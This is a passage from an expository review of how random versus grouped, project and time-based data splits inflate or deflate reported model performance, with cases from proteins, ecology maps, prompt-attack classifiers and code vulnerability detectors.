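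Prediction can be far harder when both members of a pair are unlike those in training. *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction* retested four models that predict whether an enzyme, a kind of protein, acts on a given molecule. Their AUCs were 0.93 to 0.96 on the split that researchers usually use, and still 0.88 to 0.91 when the test proteins were unlike any in training. AUCs fell to between 0.57 and 0.79 when the molecules were absent from training, and to between 0.52 and 0.55, barely better than guessing, when both proteins and molecules were unlike those in training. The models' performance seems to have depended mostly on whether the molecule was in the training data, which grouping by protein alone would not have revealed.

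### When records are similar by degree

Datasets of proteins and drug-like molecules often don't list which records belong to the same group, so the groups have to be inferred from the data. Proteins that descend from a common ancestor have similar sequences, and chemists who find a promising molecule make dozens of variants of it. The method for near-duplicates also works here with a looser threshold. It links similar records, and each resulting cluster is treated as a group.

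*Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for large datasets. The program uses an approximate search to find similar pairs, because the time needed to compare every pair grows with the square of the number of records. If a component is too large, the program divides it into communities, which are sets of records with many links among themselves and few to other records. Some links still cross from training to test after that, so the program can remove every training record linked to a test record.

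They tested it on 11,059 peptides (short chains of amino acids), predicting how strongly each one inhibits the bacterium *E. coli*. They linked peptides with more than 50% sequence identity, the share of positions that match once the sequences are aligned. The comparison also included MMseqs2, a standard program for clustering proteins, whose shortcuts can put similar peptides into different clusters. All three splits used training sets of the same size. The scores are Pearson correlations between predicted and measured strength, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship.

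| Split | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| MMseqs2 clusters | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Refnd | 0.516 | 0.505 |

The neural network led by 0.065 under the random split and was slightly behind under the strict one. Anyone choosing a model by the random split would have picked the network for an advantage that mostly disappears on new peptide families.

Lavertu and colleagues also grouped the test peptides from one random split by their similarity to the closest training peptide. The network's correlation was 0.729 for the 1,494 test peptides that had a training peptide at 80% identity or more. It was 0.498 for the 231 that had none above 50%, close to the 0.505 from Refnd's split. The linear model's correlation on those 231 was 0.448, somewhat below its strict score of 0.516, but a correlation from so few peptides is imprecise.

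Stricter splitting leaves less data to use. Refnd's training, validation and test sets together had 8,869 peptides on average, about a fifth fewer than the full dataset. The peptide data could not be used to check whether 0.505 was the right forecast, because there were no later peptides with known answers.

The same research group ran that check on simulated data in *ReLaG* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026). They generated two sets of artificial peptides, each with 15,000 sequences in 1,000 families, and used one for training and testing and the other to stand in for future data. They repeated this 100 times. Under a random split, 98.4% of the test peptides had a close relative in training, and the correlation was 0.86 on the test data but only 0.74 on the future data. The average difference between the two scores was at most 0.006 when the split followed the true families or the groups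 found by any of three grouping programs.

This is good evidence that grouping can give the right answer, but the simulation drew its future data entirely from new families, which is the situation grouped splits are designed for. If half of the future peptides belonged to known families, the true score would be in between.

#### Minimising similarity

DataSAIL, one of the three programs, has no fixed limit on similarity. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, define the leakage of a split π as the total similarity between records in different sets:

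$$L(\pi) = \sum_{\pi(x)\neq\pi(x')} \mathrm{sim}(x,x')\,\kappa(x)\,\kappa(x')$$

Here x and x′ are records or clusters of records, π(x) is the set containing x, and κ(x) is the number of records in x. Clusters of 10 and 20 records with a similarity of 0.3 add 60 to the total if they are in different sets, and nothing if they are in the same set. DataSAIL looks for the split with the smallest total, while limiting how far each set can differ from its intended size and share of each label.

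Joeres and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Their program therefore groups the records into a modest number of clusters and passes these to a general-purpose optimiser. On one dataset of toxic chemicals, about 50 clusters gave good splits, and using more than 150 brought no improvement. For data with two sides, such as a drug and its target, the program discards pairs whose members end up in different sets.

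*Addendum* (Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina, 2026), a follow-up, compared DataSAIL's splits with those that came with the datasets. DataSAIL had the lower leakage score on all 14 datasets of one chemistry collection and nearly everywhere else. The exception was PINDER, a collection of protein pairs, whose own split scored 0.0068 against DataSAIL's 0.0140.

A lower leakage score means a harder test, but not necessarily a more accurate estimate of performance. In the ReLaG simulation, DataSAIL left 46.5% of the test peptides with a close relative in training, yet its estimate was as good as the others'. Joeres and colleagues warn that DataSAIL's splits give overly pessimistic results if future data will resemble the training data. They also recommend turning on the limits for label shares when similar records tend to have the same label, since otherwise the program will gather records with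 one label on one side.

#### Choosing the measure and the threshold

Whether grouping similar records prevents leakage depends largely on how similarity is measured. *Revealing data leakage in protein interaction benchmarks* (2024) reports major leakage in splits of protein complexes based on sequence similarity. It recommends comparing the three-dimensional shapes of the surfaces where the proteins touch.

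Most people choose the threshold by convention, such as 50% identity for proteins. ReLaG instead chooses it using a sample of the data the model will be applied to, which need not have labels. At each of a range of thresholds, it measures the distances between training clusters and the distances from the new data's clusters to the training clusters. It picks the threshold at which these two sets of distances match best. This is close to the distance matching that Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend for maps.

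The method gave sensible answers in three situations. For images of handwritten digits, which have no family structure, it chose a threshold of zero, so each image was its own group and the split was an ordinary random one. For antimicrobial peptides, it chose a distance of 0.55. For BELKA, a drug discovery competition, no threshold came close to matching. All of BELKA's training molecules have a chemical core that is missing from the molecules in its hardest test, so no split of the training data could have predicted the score on that test. None of the roughly 2,000 competing teams beat random guessing on it.

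### The dispute over map blocks

Environmental scientists have argued for years over how strictly to separate similar records. Mapped records become less similar the farther apart they are, and there are no natural boundaries at which to split them.

*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) used inventories of 11.8 million trees in central Africa, summarised in about 60,000 one-kilometre squares. The researchers trained a random forest to predict the biomass of each square from satellite images, climate and terrain. Random ten-fold cross-validation gave an R² of 0.53. When they grouped the squares into 44 geographic clusters and held out whole clusters, R² fell to 0.14. The typical error rose from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare, close to the 82 tonnes per hectare they got by always predicting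 the average biomass.

They then predicted the biomass of one square at a time, after removing all training squares within a given radius of it. R² was 0.50 with nothing removed, about 0.15 at 50 kilometres and practically zero beyond 100. A model given only the coordinates of each square did about as well as the one given all the satellite and climate data. So the model had mostly learned to identify each square's location and copy the biomass of nearby squares.

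Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, objected that this was the wrong test. In their Amazon simulation, which Linnenbrink and colleagues later repeated and extended, random folds were also nearly unbiased for evenly spread samples and too optimistic for clustered ones. But holding out geographic clusters made the error look too large in all three sampling layouts, including the clustered one, and removing all training squares within 350 kilometres made it look much too large.

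They argue that if the goal is to estimate the average error over the map, and most of the map is close to some sample, then a test that uses only distant squares measures the wrong thing. They recommend drawing separate test sites at random, with a known chance of selection for every place. Some of these sites will be near training sites, but in the same proportion as in the rest of the map.

The two results are compatible. Ploton and colleagues' forest plots form dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them, and Wadoux and colleagues also found random folds too optimistic for that layout. An R² of 0.53 is therefore too high for the map as a whole. But the R² near zero applies only to places more than 100 kilometres from any plot. Near the plots, the model does predict about half the variation, even if it does so by copying values from nearby plots. Ploton and colleagues also published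 a map of the expected R² at each place, based on its distance from the nearest plot, which is more useful than either single score.

Roberts et al. (2017), in a review that favours blocking, had already warned that it can force a model to extrapolate and so overstate the error for places that the data cover well. Wadoux and colleagues measured how large this overstatement can be. Their case against spatial folds is strongest for evenly spread samples. In the later simulation by Linnenbrink and colleagues, matching the distances worked for both even and clustered samples, so there is little reason to choose only between random folds and blocks.

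### The source dataset as a group

Researchers often build a large dataset by merging smaller ones, and then the source of a record can reveal its label. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied this problem in classifiers that detect malicious prompts, which are texts that try to make an AI system break its rules or follow an attacker's instructions. Fomin merged 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts in total. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising, say, the format of an old collection of company emails and calling everything in it harmless.

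Fomin tested a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations as it processes the prompt. He compared ordinary five-fold cross-validation with a split that holds out one entire dataset at a time. Two of the datasets came from password-guessing games with identical instructions, so he first merged them to prevent one from being in the training data while the other was held out. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Across four language models, the gap was 8.0 to 16.5 points.

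Six of the datasets came with official test sets, but these still overstated performance. The AUC on them was 0.997 because their prompts had the same sources as the training prompts. On individual datasets, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points higher under the official split than when the whole dataset was held out of training. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source correctly 96.6% of the time, so the source was an easy shortcut to learn.

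The gap is not due only to datasets with one label, because it was 12.5 points on the five mixed datasets that Fomin examined separately. Balancing the classes, reweighting the examples and training the probe to ignore the source did not close it. A held-out dataset may also contain a kind of attack that none of the others do, so part of the gap probably comes from harder cases.

A split can instead hold out whole types of attack. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports an accuracy of 100.0% on a random split and 75.5% when three types of attack were missing from training. In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt. The 24.5-point drop therefore combines the effect of near-copies with the difficulty of new attacks. Separating the two would take a third split that keeps prompts with the same opening on the same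 side but leaves every attack type in training.

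## How much does splitting by project lower the scores of code models?

In studies that scored the same kinds of code model with and without splitting by project, the project split lowered F1 by 0.02 to 0.42. Most of these studies covered vulnerability detection, where the model labels one function as vulnerable or safe. Some of the largest drops have causes other than the model's unfamiliarity with the test projects.

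### Two tests on one dataset

Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection*, retrained published detectors on BigVul, which has 188,636 C and C++ functions from 310 projects. In each of five rounds, they drew whole projects at random until they had slightly more than 10,000 functions, and used these as the unseen-project test set. They then split the remaining functions at random into a second test set of 10,000, a validation set of 10,000 and a training set of about 158,000. Every model scored higher on the second test set, whose functions mostly came from projects in the training data. The gap in F1 was 0.11 on average and 0.32 at most.

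Each model was trained once and scored on both test sets, so the gap cannot come from a difference in training. It is also larger than the usual variation between training runs. On another dataset, Devign, the F1 scores of a model retrained from different random starting values had an average standard deviation of 0.029.

However, the two test sets contain different code. Chrome accounts for 76,000 of BigVul's functions, so it cannot have been among the held-out projects, whose test set has little more than 10,000 functions. About 40% of the randomly drawn test set therefore came from Chrome, compared with none of the held-out-project test set. If Chrome's functions are easier to classify, part of the gap in scores is not due to the model's familiarity with the test projects. A cleaner experiment would use the same test functions for two models trained on equally many functions, with other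 code from the test projects included in only one training set.

Scores also depend on which projects are held out. The F1 of LineVul, a detector built on the pretrained network CodeBERT, varied widely across the five sets of unseen projects, so a score from only one set can be misleading.

Two members of the same team later ran a similar comparison on BigVul to test their own detector, DeepDFA. In *Dataflow Analysis-Inspired Deep Learning for Efficient Vulnerability Detection*, Steenhoek, Gao and Le (2024) held out 10,000 functions in each setting, picking them at random in one and taking them from randomly chosen projects in the other. They averaged the results over five selections of projects. The last two rows of the table are for models that combine DeepDFA with a larger network.

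| Model | F1, random split | F1, project split | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | 0.840 | 0.714 | 0.127 |
| UniXcoder | 0.863 | 0.767 | 0.096 |
| DeepDFA | 0.705 | 0.686 | 0.019 |
| DeepDFA + LineVul | 0.879 | 0.719 | 0.160 |
| DeepDFA + UniXcoder | 0.899 | 0.781 | 0.118 |

LineVul and UniXcoder take the text of a function as input, including every name in it. DeepDFA takes a graph of the order in which statements can run. For each statement that sets a variable, the graph records the library function called, the data type, any constants and the operators. For `str = malloc(10 * argc)`, it records `malloc`, `char*`, `10` and `*`, but not the name `str`. DeepDFA also keeps only the 1,000 most common values of each kind in the training set, so its input omits most of what is specific to one project.

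This probably explains why DeepDFA lost so little, but it was still the weakest of the five on unseen projects. LineVul's lead over it shrank from 0.135 under the random split to 0.028 under the project split. A small drop therefore does not mean that a model is the best choice for new projects. The random split also exaggerated what DeepDFA adds to the larger networks. Combining DeepDFA with LineVul raised F1 by 0.039 under the random split but by only 0.005 under the project split.

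The random-split and project-split scores have to come from the same experiment. LineVul reached an F1 of 0.932 on the random split its creators published, 0.09 more than on the random split in the table. Subtracting the project-split score from 0.932 would give a drop of 0.22 instead of 0.13.

### Ninety-five unseen projects

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) found a much larger drop in *DIVERSEVUL*. They merged their new dataset with five older ones, which gave 523,956 C and C++ functions, 41,377 of them labelled vulnerable. They trained 11 kinds of model on a random 80% of the merged data and tested them on a random 10%. In a separate experiment, they set aside 95 randomly chosen projects from the older datasets, trained on the other projects and tested on those 95.

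| Model | Parameters (millions) | F1, random split | F1, 95 unseen projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal | 1.3 | 0.298 | 0.087 |
| RoBERTa | 125 | 0.350 | 0.044 |
| CodeBERT | 125 | 0.379 | 0.119 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 | 0.368 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 Base | 117 | 0.330 | 0.060 |
| CodeGPT | 124 | 0.352 | 0.077 |
| PolyCoder | 160 | 0.320 | 0.114 |
| T5 Base | 220 | 0.423 | 0.097 |
| CodeT5 Small | 60 | 0.451 | 0.094 |
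| CodeT5 Base | 220 | 0.457 | 0.091 |
| NatGen | 220 | 0.472 | 0.093 |

Splitting by project also changes the ranking of the models. NatGen drops from first under the random split to fifth on unseen projects, while PolyCoder rises from second-to-last to second. However, the scores on unseen projects are so low and close together that another draw of 95 projects might change the ranking again.

Part of the drop comes from the smaller share of vulnerable functions in the unseen projects. Chen and colleagues did not set out to vary this share, but one can work it out from the accuracy A, the recall R and the false positive rate F, which is the share of safe functions that the model flags:

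$$p = \frac{1 - F - A}{1 - F - R}$$

On the unseen projects, NatGen has an accuracy of 0.9549, a recall of 0.0635 and a false positive rate of 0.0114, which imply that 0.0337/0.9251, or 3.6%, of the functions are vulnerable. In the random test set, about 7.9% are. Precision falls when positives are rarer, so even if NatGen had kept its recall of 43% and its false positive rate of 3.5% from the random split, its F1 would have fallen from 0.47 to about 0.37 on a test set with 3.6% vulnerable functions. The lower share of vulnerable functions thus explains about 0.10 of the 0.38 drop in F1. The rest comes mainly from recall, which fell to 6%.

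More training data helped a little. When Chen and colleagues added their own dataset to the older ones, F1 on the unseen projects rose for 10 of the 11 models, including CodeBERT, which went from 0.062 to 0.119. Giving more weight in training to errors on vulnerable functions raised CodeT5 Small from 0.094 to 0.172, but the same model scored about 0.50 on functions from projects it had seen.

Training on a wider variety of projects does not always improve a model's scores. Steenhoek and colleagues trained models on 76,000 functions from Chrome alone, and on the same number from about 50 other projects. Five of the six models had a higher median F1 after training on Chrome. Their description does not make clear whether the test functions included Chrome code, which would have favoured the models trained on it.

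### A score of zero and the fixed threshold

The largest drop, from 0.42 to 0, is on Java code. Szolnoki and Antal published JavaVulBench in July 2026 with several ready-made splits, and tested four fine-tuned models on them, meaning pretrained networks trained further on labelled examples of the task. The table gives F1 on each test set. The time split tests on vulnerabilities published later than those in training, and the last row gives results on whole families of weakness that are missing from training.

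| Split | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | UniXcoder | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.422 | 0.343 | 0.446 | 0.341 |
| Project | 0.000 | 0.256 | 0.298 | 0.062 |
| Time | 0.000 | 0.097 | 0.171 | 0.335 |
| Unseen weakness family | 0.118 | 0.159 | 0.345 | not given |

CodeBERT may have learned something despite its F1 of zero on the unseen projects. It gives each function a probability of being vulnerable, and the researchers count the function as flagged if that probability is at least 0.5. CodeBERT flagged no functions in the unseen projects, so its recall and F1 were zero, however well its probabilities ranked vulnerable functions above safe ones.

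Suppose a model estimates the probability that each of ten test functions is vulnerable. The three vulnerable functions get 0.42, 0.38 and 0.20. One of the seven safe functions gets 0.40, and the others get less than 0.30. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags nothing and F1 is 0. At a threshold of 0.35, the same model with the same probabilities flags three functions, two of them correctly, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67.

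PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, covers all thresholds. For a random ordering, it roughly equals the share of positives, which is 17% in JavaVulBench as a whole. On the project split, PR-AUC was 0.347 for CodeBERT, 0.346 for UniXcoder, 0.366 for GraphCodeBERT and 0.310 for DeepSeek-Coder. The four models ordered the functions about equally well, so most of the spread in their F1 scores, from 0 to 0.298, comes from where their probabilities fell relative to the 0.5 threshold.

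Szolnoki and Antal argue that CodeBERT failed because the held-out projects call libraries that barely appear in its pretraining code. That can't be the whole explanation, because GraphCodeBERT was pretrained on the same collection of functions and still reached 0.256. A more general reason is that only about one function in six in this dataset is vulnerable, so a model that finds no familiar cues in a new project will tend to give probabilities near that base rate, well below 0.5.

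Developers can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on validation projects that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. They also need to report a measure like PR-AUC for both splits. Without a PR-AUC for the random split, readers can't tell how much of the drop in F1 came from worse ordering and how much from the threshold.

### Why the capacity to memorise matters

The clearest evidence on capacity comes from a different task. In *CratesBump*, Hassnain (2026) collected about 2.1 million pairs of consecutive releases of Rust packages (crates) and published the dataset in November. A model has to predict whether the new release is a major, minor or patch version from 41 features, which include code changes and recent activity in the project's GitHub repository.

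One repository often contains several crates, which share its activity figures and often its release dates. Hassnain compared holding out whole repositories with holding out single crates, which could put crates from the same repository on both sides of the split. Scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Always guessing the most common label gives 0.236.

| Random forest | Whole repositories held out | Single crates held out |
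|---|---|---|
| Tuned settings | 0.448 | 0.461 |
| Original, deeper settings | 0.455 | 0.612 |

A decision tree sorts records by a series of questions, such as whether the repository had more than 37 commits since the last release. If nothing limits its depth, it can keep splitting the records until each final group contains only one label. It can then isolate the releases that one repository made on one day by their exact combination of commits, authors and issues. A sister crate in the test set has the same combination, so the tree gives it the same label, which is probably right because the crates were released together. A shallower tree stops splitting while each group still mixes many repositories, so it can't memorize these combinations.

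A check on the features supports this explanation. Hassnain shuffled the values of one family of features at a time in a test set of unseen repositories and measured how much the score fell. Shuffling the commit features lowered the tuned forest's score by 0.008 and the deeper one's by 0.046. For issues and pull requests (proposed code changes), the drops were 0.004 and 0.027.

The two forests' scores differ by only 0.007 on new repositories, but the deeper one appears to lead by 0.151 when single crates are held out. Someone who picked the settings using the crate split would choose the deeper forest, which memorises more, and would expect it to score 0.612 on new repositories, where it scores 0.455. Holding out crates is a grouped split, but the groups are too narrow.

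As with copies, a neural network's number of parameters does not reliably predict how much it memorises in this way. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, CodeT5 Base has almost four times as many parameters as CodeT5 Small, yet their F1 scores fell by similar amounts, 0.37 and 0.36 respectively. ReVeal has only 1.3 million parameters and still lost 71% of its F1. DeepDFA is even smaller, but it also never sees most names, so its results cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of hiding names. Capacity raises a random-split score only when the input contains something that identifies the group, such as the GitHub figures for crates or the names in code.

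### Comparisons that change more than the split

Some of the most striking drops in this field come from experiments that changed the dataset as well as the split. The best-known is the PrimeVul experiment, in which Ding and colleagues trained five models on BigVul and tested them on both BigVul and PrimeVul, then trained and tested them on PrimeVul. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
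|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 0.649 | 0.058 | 0.197 |
| CodeBERT | 0.629 | 0.045 | 0.209 |
| UniXcoder | 0.655 | 0.019 | 0.214 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.683 | 0.031 | 0.181 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 0.673 | 0.019 | 0.196 |

The score of StarCoder2, with 7 billion parameters, fell from 0.683 on BigVul to 0.031 on PrimeVul, and retraining raised it only to 0.181. These results do not measure the effect of splitting by project, because the same project can appear in both PrimeVul's training and test sets. PrimeVul's training set contains the oldest 80% of commits, and functions from the same commit stay in the same set. The two datasets also differ in other ways. Some vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set also appear in its training set, while none in PrimeVul's do. About 6% of BigVul's functions are labelled vulnerable, compared with 2.7% of PrimeVul's test set.

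BigVul and PrimeVul differ most in their labels. BigVul follows the usual rule that every function changed by a security fix counts as vulnerable, even if the commit only adjusted its spacing. PrimeVul labels a function vulnerable if it was the only one the commit changed, or if the public description of the vulnerability points to it. When Ding and colleagues checked samples by hand, 86% of the labels based on a single changed function were right, as were 92% of those based on the description. Chen and colleagues had found that only 25% of BigVul's labels were right in a sample of roughly 30 functions.

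The BigVul figure limits the F1 that a detector can reach by flagging only real vulnerabilities. If 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable really are, and every function labelled safe is safe, a perfect detector would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, giving an F1 of 0.40. Even if the true share were 40%, its F1 would be only 0.57. StarCoder2's 0.683 and the 0.714 that LineVul reached on unseen BigVul projects are both higher, so these models must have learned partly to predict which functions the labelling procedure picks out. That skill carries over to other projects in the same dataset, so a project split doesn't expose it. This is one reason why BigVul scores stay high after splitting by project.

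A badly placed threshold explains at most part of the drop on PrimeVul. Ding and colleagues also set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 0.5% of the safe functions. StarCoder2 then found 31% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul and 3% in PrimeVul. After retraining, it found 10% in PrimeVul.

Szolnoki and Antal write that their results reproduce a finding by Chakraborty and colleagues that the choice of split inflated F1 by 15 to 40 points for C and C++. They cite the 2022 journal version of that paper, which may compare random splits with a project split. The 2020 version, *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), makes no such comparison because it used only random splits, repeated 30 times.

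The 2020 version does report two drops from published scores. The four detectors had reached F1 scores of up to 0.85, mostly on artificial or simplified programs. When Chakraborty and colleagues applied the trained detectors to functions from real projects, F1 was on average 73% lower than the published figures. After retraining on the real functions, it was still 54% lower. Both drops are percentages of the published score, not percentage points. One of the detectors, VulDeePecker, fell from an F1 of 0.854 to 0.122 on code from Chromium and Debian, and retraining raised it to 0.157.

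The original data differed from the new data in many ways. After VulDeePecker's preprocessing, 67% of its original examples were duplicates, and 31% of the examples were vulnerable, compared with 9% of the Chromium and Debian functions. Steenhoek and colleagues reran ReVeal, the detector that Chakraborty's team had proposed, and got an F1 of 0.56 instead of 0.64. Chakraborty's team confirmed that the rerun had fixed a leakage error in their original experiment.

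The drops in JavaVulBench only partly match the range of 15 to 40 points. DeepSeek-Coder lost 28 points and UniXcoder just under 15, but GraphCodeBERT lost only 9. CodeBERT lost 42, though the size of that drop depends on the threshold.

A test set of new vulnerabilities can still come from projects in the training data. Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, collected 200 vulnerabilities disclosed since May 2025 and found that detectors trained on older datasets did far worse on them. All 200 are from Linux and Chromium, which are also in BigVul. For a detector trained on BigVul, this test therefore changes the date, the collection method and the share of vulnerable functions, but not the projects.

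Scores on small external tests need to be compared with the score of a trivial rule, such as flagging every function. Steenhoek and colleagues also ran their detectors on 17 faulty and 5 repaired functions from DbgBench, a set of real bugs in C programs from outside BigVul. LineVul and UniXcoder flagged none of the 22. DeepDFA flagged 8.7 of the faulty functions on average over three training runs, but also 2 of the 5 repaired ones, so it was right 53% of the time. Flagging every function would have been right 77% of the time.

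### Which models these results describe

Nearly all the models in these comparisons are small by current standards. Most have fewer than 250 million parameters, and the largest has 7 billion. The researchers trained or fine-tuned them on thousands of labelled functions, which is how a model learns to associate a certain naming style with vulnerable code.

A large language model that is only prompted doesn't learn from the training set, so moving projects between the training and test sets can't affect it in this way. Its score can still change because the test functions change, and its pretraining data may have included the project, which no split of the labelled data controls. Szolnoki and Antal gave eight prompted models 200 functions from the unseen projects. GPT-4o had the highest F1, 0.419, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 0.416. The best fine-tuned model scored 0.298, but on the full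 test set, so the figures are not directly comparable.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which are well ahead of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the results are weak evidence of how well current frontier models find vulnerabilities. Even for the models tested, 200 functions is a small sample. If it has the same share of vulnerable functions as the whole dataset, it contains about 34, and detecting four more of them would raise recall by 12 points.

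## Should test data be later than training data?

A project split imitates a tool used only on projects outside its training data. Many tools are instead used on new code from projects they were trained on. For example, a company might train a model on its own code every January and use it on new code until the next January. A time split imitates this use. It dates each record and puts the oldest in the training set and the newest in the test set, usually with the validation set in between.

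### Three splits for three uses

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization*, compared the time split with the random and project splits for writing the comment that describes a Java method (a function) and for choosing the method's name. They paired each split with a way a developer might use the model.

- Random split: Alice has commented only some of the methods in her project. She trains a model on those and on other people's projects, and the model fills in the missing comments for old and new methods alike.
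- Project split: Alice has written no comments at all. She trains a model on other people's projects and runs it on hers.
- Time split: Alice comments each method as she finishes it. Her company trains a model on all the code available at some date, hers included, and she uses that model until the next version comes out.

Nie and colleagues consider the last use the most realistic. Of the 18 earlier papers they found on these tasks, 15 used a random split, 4 used a project split and none used a time split.

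The BigVul comparison by Steenhoek and colleagues used different test functions for each split. Nie and colleagues avoided that problem. They collected 77,475 commented methods from 160 popular Java projects and dated each one by the first of three yearly snapshots that contained it. Their time split trains on methods that existed by the start of 2019, validates on those that appeared during 2019 and tests on those from 2020. They cut the training sets for all three splits to 50,879 methods. For each pair of splits, they removed exact copies of training methods and scored both models on the remaining methods in both test sets.

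The two numbers in each table cell are computed on the same test methods. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a generated comment shares with the human-written one. F1, given here as a percentage, measures the overlap between the words in the predicted name and those in the real one.

| Model | Measure | Random / project | Random / time | Project / time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
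| Transformer | BLEU | 58.1 / 14.1 | 65.6 / 56.3 | 14.3 / 56.1 |
| Seq2Seq | BLEU | 53.8 / 13.7 | 61.7 / 53.2 | 13.4 / 53.3 |
| DeepComHybrid | BLEU | 45.0 / 11.4 | 52.6 / 43.2 | 11.0 / 45.6 |
| Code2Vec | F1 | 57.9 / 16.7 | 63.7 / 56.2 | 13.0 / 53.9 |
| Code2Seq | F1 | 46.5 / 33.0 | 46.9 / 42.9 | 28.8 / 40.6 |

The random split gave the highest score every time. On methods from 2020, the Transformer scored 65.6 with the random split and 56.3 with the time split. The 9.3-point difference is roughly the gain from training on code written in the same period as the test code, and Alice's model could not have trained on such code.

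The last column matters most for choosing between a project split and a time split. A Transformer that had seen the test projects' code up to the end of 2018 scored a BLEU of 56.1. A Transformer that had never seen those projects scored 14.3 on the same methods, although its training data ran to the end of 2020. If a company plans to retrain its tool on the user's own project, a project split will forecast about a quarter of the score the tool will reach. The strictest split can therefore understate performance, as holding out distant blocks of forest did for some biomass maps.

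The ranking changes too. Code2Seq has about twice the F1 of Code2Vec under the project split, but Code2Vec leads by 13 points under the time split. Code2Vec picks a name from the list of names in its training set, whereas Code2Seq assembles one from word pieces. Developers reuse names within a project, so the list works well there, but it often lacks the names that an unfamiliar project uses. Someone who chose a naming tool for an established project based on a project split would therefore have picked the weaker one.

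Much of the benefit of training on code from the same project comes from repetition. In the shared test sets, 56.3% of the comments and 72.5% of the names also occur word for word in the training data. When Nie and colleagues removed those cases, the Transformer's BLEU was 17.8 under the time split and 11.6 under the project split, a gap of 6 points, down from 42. Code2Seq then beat Code2Vec under all three splits, for example by 30.3 to 14.3 under the time split. That comparison puts Code2Vec at a disadvantage because it can't produce a name outside its list.

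As with copied code, whether the repeated comments belong in the test set depends on what people will use the tool for. Developers do write the same comment many times, and a tool that supplies it saves typing. But if someone edited a method in 2020 and left its comment alone, the training set has the old version and the test set has the new one, with the same comment. Nobody needs a tool to write that comment again, so 56.1 probably overstates performance on newly written methods.

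A time split does not always give a higher score than a project split. On JavaVulBench, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder did worse on later vulnerabilities than on unseen projects. Nie and colleagues also describe a combined split that trains on the earlier code of some projects and tests on the later code of others. This suits a vendor who sells a tool to new customers and can't train on their code. It is stricter than either split alone, and too strict for a tool that does learn from the customer's project.

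### Lines born in the same commit

Splitting by time also prevents a kind of leakage that careful choice of inputs does not. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) studied how long lines of code survive, using 32.5 million line births in 120 TypeScript repositories. A birth is the first appearance of a line or of a rewritten version of it. The prediction models use up to 196 features, all known at birth, which cover the line's text, its location in the project, its author and the other changes in the same commit.

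One outcome the models predict is removal, meaning that a line disappears with its whole file or in a commit that deletes more than twenty lines of the file. Gurov scores the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of lines in which the line with the higher predicted risk has the shorter lifetime. As with AUC, a random ranking gives 0.5.

An early diagnostic model, tested with a split by file, reached an AUC of 0.92 for predicting whether a line would die within ninety days. The split looks harmless because no feature comes from the future, but Gurov did not believe the result. He took the lines created in one half-year and split them into training and test sets in several ways.

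| How training and test lines are separated | Concordance for removal |
|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| By the event that deleted them | 0.77 |
| By the commit that added them, or by directory | about 0.75 |
| Forward in time | 0.72 |

Suppose a commit adds an experimental feature across ten files, and the team drops the feature two months later. The added lines all have the same author, hour and commit size, and most are deleted together. A split by file puts some of the ten files in the training set and some in the test set, so the model can learn that lines with this exact combination of values are deleted early. The Rust packages that shared a repository's activity figures caused the same kind of leak.

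Lines added in the same commit inflated concordance more than lines deleted in the same event. Keeping every birth commit on one side of the split lowered concordance to about 0.75, even though lines deleted together could still land on both sides. Keeping every deletion event on one side lowered it only to 0.77. Gurov at first blamed the shared deletions, and 100 deletion events did account for 44% of the lines in one test half-year that were gone within a year.

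About 0.08 of the total drop of 0.11 comes from separating commits, so a split by commit would have been enough to find most of the problem. The remaining 0.03 is harder to interpret because the forward model also trains on different lines, all those added before the cutoff. Scoring each project separately does not remove the leak. Within projects, concordance was 0.71 with the file split and 0.61 with the forward-in-time split. For small local edits, which depend more on the individual line, the leak added only about 0.06.

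A time split automatically keeps each commit within one set, provided the cutoff falls between two commits. Ding and colleagues split PrimeVul by commit date and kept commits whole, partly because of problems they had found in older datasets. Some commits fixed the same flaw in several functions in the same way, and a random split scatters those functions across the training, validation and test sets. It can also put the repaired version of a function in the training set and the older, vulnerable version in the test set. With a time split, the same project can still appear in more than one set, and new files can contain code pasted from old ones, so copies still need to be handled separately.

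### The mix of cases changes

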